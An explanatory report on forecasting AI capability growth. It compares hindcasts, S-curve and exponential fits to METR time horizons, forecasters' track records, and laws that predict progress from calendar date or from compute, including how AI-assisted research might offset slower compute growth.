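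Epoch AI used expanding-window validation, which is hindcasting with a record that grows by one observation at a time. The first forecasts started between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure, when each curve had at least four or five points to fit. Epoch AI calculated the forecast errors for the next observation and for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. It had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance.

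The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, for example by including only models that set a record or only the main releases of three large developers, partly because a burst of releases can look like faster progress. They tested how secure each ranking was by removing single observations or short stretches of data and checking whether the winner changed.

The reasoning split performed best across the combined results for the ECI, the METR time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On each measure, several accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split, so the test could not determine a precise growth rate. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

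A single line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test might have missed a change of pace.

The reasoning split succeeded even though extra parameters made the Nordhaus formula's forecasts worse. But the split relies on information that a forecaster would not have had, as Wright's law does when it is given true production figures. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, and nobody in early 2024 could have known that such models would appear or improve faster. The researchers included the split after seeing the change it describes. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but not that a forecaster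 could have predicted the speedup.

Six months is also a short forecast horizon. In the ten-year example with the invented device, Moore's law and Wright's law were almost indistinguishable after one year. A curve that predicts the next few models well may still be badly wrong about 2030. Only the two curves that allow separate lines could represent a slowdown, because Epoch AI allowed the smooth ones only to speed up.

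A second acceleration may have followed. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the change to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

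### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% METR time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit the period of fastest growth in time horizons, measured in minutes, was already over.

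The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. However, this comparison uses only the data that Ge and colleagues fitted. It also favours the logistic curve, which they fitted to minimise squared errors in minutes, whereas METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, the last few models matter far more than the early ones, whose horizons were so short that no plausible curve could miss them by much.

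Their second model multiplies an S-curve for basic ability, with an inflection point in November 2024, by one for reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026. It follows METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows rapidly until it passes the last inflection point. On this view, exponential progress comes from a series of breakthroughs, each taking over as the previous one fades, and exponential growth will stop if no new breakthrough arrives.

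A logistic curve is at half its plateau on its inflection date, so doubling the horizon around that date gives an estimate of the simple curve's plateau. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The horizon at the inflection date is therefore about 100 minutes, which puts the plateau at roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone was weak evidence against a plateau. By April 2026, the 80% METR time horizon had reached three hours, and the 50% horizon is always longer. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. There would have been no need for that warning if models had levelled off near three hours.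 The revised tasks give higher readings than the original ones, by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, but these increases are much too small to explain the difference.

The simple curve's plateau was therefore far too low, as Wagenvoort's simulations would lead one to expect. METR had rejected logistic fits for a similar reason, because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. There has been less time to test the model with two S-curves. But it followed the seven-month doubling until mid-2026, and actual progress was already faster by then. METR's November results also show no plateau on tasks that software can score.

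Ge and colleagues did not offer either model as a firm forecast, and they also considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their estimated ceiling was wrong, but that does not refute their argument about successive breakthroughs. The argument is consistent with Epoch AI's split between reasoning and non-reasoning models and with the break Nordhaus found in the history of computing.

### Forecasts made before the results were known

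In any hindcast, researchers may have chosen their curves with the outcome in mind, a risk that recorded forecasts avoid. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of progress. Many of the predictions came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
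|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% METR time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

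Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

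Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equal progress, although at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

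Forecasters who assumed strong acceleration were also wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress keeps speeding up, is one of the more accurate forecasts, but Todd reports that events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. However, it underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading developers by the end of the year may be too high.

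This evidence is less independent than the number of forecasts suggests. Reasoning models improved mathematics and programming scores at the same time, and better models brought in more revenue, so many of the misses may have one cause. The same problem limited the comparison of six energy technologies. Todd's results also cover a single period of fast progress, so they are weak evidence of how people would forecast a slowdown.

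Another set of forecasts did better. Epoch AI compared survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual scores and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

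The two groups made very different FrontierMath forecasts. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, although he was one of the more optimistic members of his panel. The size of the underestimate therefore depends partly on which group made the forecast.

### Saturating benchmarks and arbitrary scales

Benchmark scores form S-curves even when capability improves steadily, because no model can score below zero or above 100%. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year and α is 1 in the formula behind the ECI. If capability starts three units below the benchmark's difficulty, the yearly scores would be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who looked only at the scores would think progress sped up for three years and then slowed down.

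The ECI avoids this false plateau by combining easier and harder benchmarks, as long as someone keeps writing harder tests. But the newest tests are difficult to place on the scale because few models have scored well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these tests are.

The scale in Ho and colleagues' model is partly arbitrary. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiplying them all by a constant and dividing every α by the same constant, leaves every predicted score unchanged. They fix the scale by using the WinoGrande benchmark as its reference. These choices don't affect whether a trend is linear, because a straight line stays straight when it is shifted or rescaled.

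Lewis (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees on a thermometer always represent the same change in temperature. Without such units, we cannot say whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. If capability C rises in a straight line, exp(C) rises exponentially, and we cannot tell from the benchmarks which of them is the real quantity.

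This objection is much stronger against gradual acceleration than against a sudden break. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a corner where the pace changes abruptly. If the arrival of reasoning models produced such a corner, it would show on any reasonable scale. Epoch AI's test only partly supports a sudden break, since smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

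The METR time horizon has the same problem even though it is measured in minutes and hours, because equal ratios of time are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

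This probably exaggerated the acceleration that began in 2024. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so most of the increase fell within the easy range. This effect cannot explain the growth since then, or the acceleration Epoch AI found on the ECI and in mathematics.

Data on long tasks is also limited. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 took place. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves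 would lower the 50% METR time horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Errors like these affect the growth rate less, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible systematic error could still change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which, at a doubling time of 131 days, would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, but this possible bias has not been tested.

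A larger uncertainty is whether the trend applies to tasks that software cannot score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can use automatic scores to train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises. This training is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

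Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would equal about five doublings, a delay of less than two years at 131 days per doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the task length in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the exponential trend on METR's tasks will overstate progress in ordinary research work by more each year.

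## Calendar time or compute as the basis for capability forecasts

Like Moore's law, METR's exponential trend predicts progress from the date, regardless of how much computing power AI developers use. Some forecasters prefer to predict AI capability from compute, much as Wright's law predicts cost from production. The two methods gave similar forecasts while compute grew steadily, but their forecasts could soon differ greatly because developers cannot keep raising their spending on compute at the recent rate for long.

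### From compute to the METR time horizon

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out how a slowdown in compute would affect the METR time horizon. Their model starts from

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the 50% METR time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A is algorithmic efficiency, expressed as a multiplier on compute. Forecasters call the product A × C effective compute. F can be any smooth function.

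Let "growth" mean the yearly rise in a natural logarithm. The equation then implies

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is roughly the percentage by which the METR time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Algorithmic efficiency depends on E, the compute used for experiments, through the equation introduced earlier, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives

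growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Suppose E grows steadily. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up, E^λ grows faster than A^β, and algorithmic progress speeds up. If they improve too quickly, it slows down. Progress settles at the rate where the two grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any adjustment to this rate takes only months while compute grows as fast as it has. They also assume that developers divide their research and development compute, R, between training and experiments in constant proportions. C, E and R then all grow at the same rate, so

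growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the METR time horizon.

The argument that γ is constant is based on historical trends. Both the METR time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ had fallen as models got larger, growth in the time horizon would have slowed relative to growth in compute.

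Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so training a model with ten times the compute and the same algorithms multiplies its METR time horizon by 2.8. They use an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. These values imply that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. In OpenAI's record, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models that share algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when METR time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

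This gave 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. The researchers fitted a single slope to all of them but allowed a different starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. Apart from those differences in level, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation (R² = 0.906).

The points levelled off slightly for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. The researchers therefore used a published formula for how training loss depends on model size and data to calculate the least compute that could have produced an equally good model. When they used this figure in place of each model's actual compute, the R² rose to 0.949.

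This is fairly good evidence that γ is stable across about four orders of magnitude of compute. But the 30 points come from only two families, so they are far from independent, and the estimate of γ is imprecise. Whitfill and colleagues used that estimate to calculate their 3.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

More importantly, the test covers only part of the argument. It compares models with the same algorithms, so it shows what extra training compute does but not whether more experiments lead to better algorithms. The Llama and Qwen results would look the same if algorithms improved with the date rather than with the number of experiments.

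### A month-long task in 2033 instead of 2029

To make a forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the compute each dollar buys would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate. On this projection, compute grows at about the historical pace until 2028 and then more slowly. For the years after 2030, they assumed that compute would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030.

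If the old trend continued, AI would reach a one-month METR time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. If compute growth slows, it would get there in 2033. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its growth must happen after compute growth slows. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by only two years.

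These delays depend heavily on the exact shape of the relationship between compute and the METR time horizon. The paper also tests a version in which γ falls as compute grows. This version fits the Llama and Qwen data only slightly better (R² of 0.972, compared with 0.949), and an extra parameter would have improved the fit anyway. But it raises the delay for the one-week horizon from two years to seven.

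### Whether the premises hold

The historical trends cannot show that compute drives the METR time horizon. By Sahal's identity, OpenAI's record could look the same if capability depended only on the date. AI has had nothing like the wartime swings in production that helped separate the effects of experience and time. The proportional relationship therefore rests on the model's assumption about what drives algorithmic progress.

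A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. If a METR time horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm grows by 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives annual growth of 2.62 in the logarithm of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 1.27 of this to algorithms, leaving 1.35 for training compute, so each accounts for about half of the growth. If algorithms improved with the date, halving the growth of training compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about a quarter.

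Algorithmic progress may depend on researchers as well as compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model both, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continues at that pace, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the METR time horizon by about 45%. Including human researchers in the model therefore barely changes the result, as long as experiments remain important.

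The assumption that capability grows at a constant rate has held up less well. The METR time horizon doubled every 196 days across models since 2019 but every 131 days across models since 2023, which is 1.5 times as fast. If capability grows in proportion to compute, the growth rate of compute should also have risen by half. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates for OpenAI show nearly steady growth in compute through 2025, although they are too rough to rule out a modest change.

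Their measure of compute may explain part of this, because it includes training and experiments but leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months of the first reasoning models, developers started using more compute for each answer, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning. Two models with the same training compute can now perform very differently if one spends far longer on each task.

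Training data could also be the input that matters most. Suppose a task consists of many subtasks, a model has a 2% chance of failing at each one, and any failure ruins the whole task. The model will succeed half the time on tasks with about 34 subtasks. If better training data cuts the failure rate to 1%, that number of subtasks rises to about 69. An exponential rise in the METR time horizon would then mean that the failure rate was falling exponentially, perhaps because developers kept adding examples of more kinds of subtask. But data, like compute, has grown roughly exponentially over time, so the trend alone cannot show whether data, compute or time is the better basis for forecasts.

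OpenAI's spending plans from 2025 are also a weak basis for forecasting the whole field, because the METR trend follows the best model from any developer. Anthropic's spending on compute has recently grown faster than OpenAI's, so the leading model in 2030 may be developed with more compute than OpenAI's projection implies.

### The case for staying with the date

The AI Futures model combines the two approaches. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it starts from METR's time-horizon trend and allows for three things that could change the trend's pace. Compute, research staff and other inputs may grow more slowly, which would slow the trend. AI may speed up AI research, which would accelerate it. Each doubling of the time horizon may also become easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

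The developers include these effects by replotting the METR time horizon against effective compute instead of the date. They then estimate how much effective compute AI will need to replace a company's entire coding staff, and simulate when it will reach that amount.

This approach represents more causes than a straight line, but it requires many more assumptions. The developers say that only some of the model's values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Their previous model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, while the December 2025 version predicted one in 2032. Most of the change came from modeling AI-assisted research differently, and less came from new evidence about AI.

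Changing one assumption can move the forecast by years. One of the developers got a median date of late 2030 for full automation of coding using his preferred settings. In a separate test, a developer assumed that each doubling takes 99% as long as the one before, and the date moved to January 2040.

One participant in the online discussion of the model argued that replotting the trend against effective compute is a mistake, because a straight line in time will forecast better unless investment nearly stops or AI greatly speeds up research. The participant argued that some research steps must happen in sequence, and more money can't speed them up. The participant also expected other effects to roughly cancel unless one became very large. For example, ideas get harder to find, but better chips help engineers design the next generation of chips.

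The participant's evidence came from semiconductors. Moore's law fitted the historical record better when plotted against the date than against the logarithm of the industry's annual revenue and investment. Cumulative investment fitted much better than the annual figure, but slightly worse than the date. Delaying the investment series by three years made no important difference.

This is weak evidence for using the date. The participant relied on a chart that an AI model had generated, and compared how well the lines fitted known data, not how well they forecast unseen data. Sahal's identity also predicts a near-tie when investment grows steadily. The comparison stopped around 2010, when the original form of Moore's law broke down. The participant conceded that cumulative investment would probably have forecast progress better after that, when investment slowed.

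The participant thought that investment slowed because Moore's law was failing, not the other way round. If so, the later data would not show that investment drives progress either. The same problem of reverse causality makes learning curves hard to interpret.

Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment would not shift the trend if a massive one would break it. The answer that opposing effects cancel may explain why progress stayed steady while investment grew steadily, but it doesn't explain why some other effect would strengthen just when investment slows.

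Another reply was that chips are the wrong comparison. Wright's law describes the cost of making chips, whereas the METR time horizon measures what a model can do, and experiments with models of different sizes show directly that this depends on training compute. The Llama and Qwen results support this reply for the direct effect of compute, which accounts for about half of past growth in the calculation above. The comparison is more reasonable for algorithmic progress, which, like progress in chips, comes from accumulated research.

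### Hindcasts with release dates and training compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches more directly in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, testing which better predicted later models' performance. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks, divided the models into four groups by release date, and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier ones.

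One method predicted benchmark scores directly from either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, using an S-shaped curve. The others first used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then converted it into a benchmark score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across benchmarks.

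The table shows the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for models at the frontier. These are models that scored higher than every earlier model or every model with less compute.

| Method | Training compute | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on the date were more accurate than those based on compute for both general measures of capability, but compute was slightly better in the direct comparison. These results understate how well the date does relative to compute, because the compute forecasts used each later model's actual training compute. A forecaster would have had to predict that compute, just as using Wright's law to forecast requires predicting production.

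In a separate comparison that included all the models, compute was the better predictor, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for the date. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their largest ones, so the date is a poor guide to how good an ordinary new model will be. The date does better at the frontier, probably because it reflects both growing compute and improving algorithms, while a model's training compute leaves out algorithms.

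This limits what the hindcast can show about Whitfill and colleagues' law, in which compute also drives algorithmic progress through experiments. Pimpale and colleagues had no data on research compute, so they could not test that version. Their frontier results also come from few models, and they counted only compute from the initial stage of training, leaving out reinforcement learning and the compute used for answering. No hindcast yet covers a period when compute growth slowed substantially.

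How people use a model can also matter more than the difference between the two predictors. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, with simple tools. The best public system using the same model solved 62%, although the model's release date and training compute were the same in both cases.

Errors in predicting compute could shift a capability forecast by a decade, even if the forecast had the relationship between compute and capability exactly right. Tom Davidson's model estimated how much effective compute would be needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at almost all intellectual work. With his original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had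 expected, and updating these inputs moved the forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Feedback from AI-assisted research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, a million AI researchers would not speed up a company's progress unless it also had more compute. The assumption therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster on the same amount of compute. If AI can make experiments more productive, for example by choosing better ones, progress will slow less than they predict.

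Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. A person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment.

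Gemini 4 Argon's score is some evidence for basing forecasts on compute. A law based on compute, unlike one based on date, predicts an unusually high score for a model trained with unusually large compute for its date. But this evidence relies on a company's explanation of a single result, and the company named compute as only one of two causes.

The steady rise before that could mean either that AI assistance had little effect or that it offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

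The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, without necessarily doing the whole job.

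The two accounts are therefore compatible. AI can save researchers a lot of time on coding while experiments and decisions still limit the rate of progress. The company may also have used AI more in the weeks between the report and the interview. The report deserves more weight on the rate of progress, because it addressed that question directly and the interview gave no comparable measurement. More frequent releases are not good evidence of faster progress either, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

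Evidence from outside the company also suggests that AI cannot yet replace researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe early results from an evaluation in which AI agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human researchers' method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved only 15% of that method's improvement, even after experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

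Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and an AI that fails to invent a method alone could still help people invent it sooner. In the assessment of Anthropic discussed earlier, METR attributed most of a rough doubling in the pace of progress there to AI, which suggests much stronger feedback. The difference between the two companies could reflect how they use AI or how the assessors measured progress. Either way, a model that excludes feedback is riskier to use now than it was in 2025.

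### If the growth of compute halves

How much the approaches differ in practice depends on how sharply compute growth slows. Suppose growth in training and research compute drops at once from 5-fold a year to about 2.2-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. A leading developer would come close to this if its compute could grow only as fast as worldwide sales of AI chips, which, measured in total computing power, are rising 2.5-fold a year.

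Suppose also that the 50% METR time horizon starts at 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.3 doublings. The table shows how many years that would take under four assumptions, for two of METR's estimates of the past doubling time. It leaves out any additional feedback from AI-assisted research.

| What drives progress | Slowdown in growth of the METR time horizon | Years, if it was doubling every 131 days | Years, if it was doubling every 196 days |
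|---|---|---|---|
| The date | None | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Training compute, with algorithms improving by date | 26% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Compute and a growing research staff | 45% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Compute alone | 50% | 2.4 | 3.6 |

With the shorter doubling time, basing the forecast on compute alone delays the forecast date for the month-long task by 1.2 years. For a task of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, the delay is 2.5 years. The choice of historical period matters about as much as the choice of law. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that rate, AI could do the month-long task within 0.8 years if progress depends on calendar time, or within 1.6 years if it depends on compute.

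AI assistance with AI development could cancel the slowdown. If compute alone sets the pace, halving compute growth would halve the growth rate of the METR time horizon. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI assistance might double that rate, in which case it would not change overall. The interval around the estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so the outcome could be anything from a clear slowdown to a further acceleration.

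If compute growth slowed, the laws' forecasts would diverge much faster for AI than they would for solar panels. With a doubling time of 131 days, the METR time horizon would grow 6.9-fold in a year if the date drives progress, but only 2.6-fold if compute does and its growth halves. The forecasts would then differ by a factor of 2.6 after one year, compared with only 1.8 after ten years for solar panels when the growth of experience halves.

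Several things could still obscure the result. Developers need time to turn new compute into a finished model, METR would need more tasks longer than 16 hours, and stronger AI assistance could arrive just as compute growth slows. The most informative evidence would come from developers that use AI in similar ways but whose compute grows at different rates.
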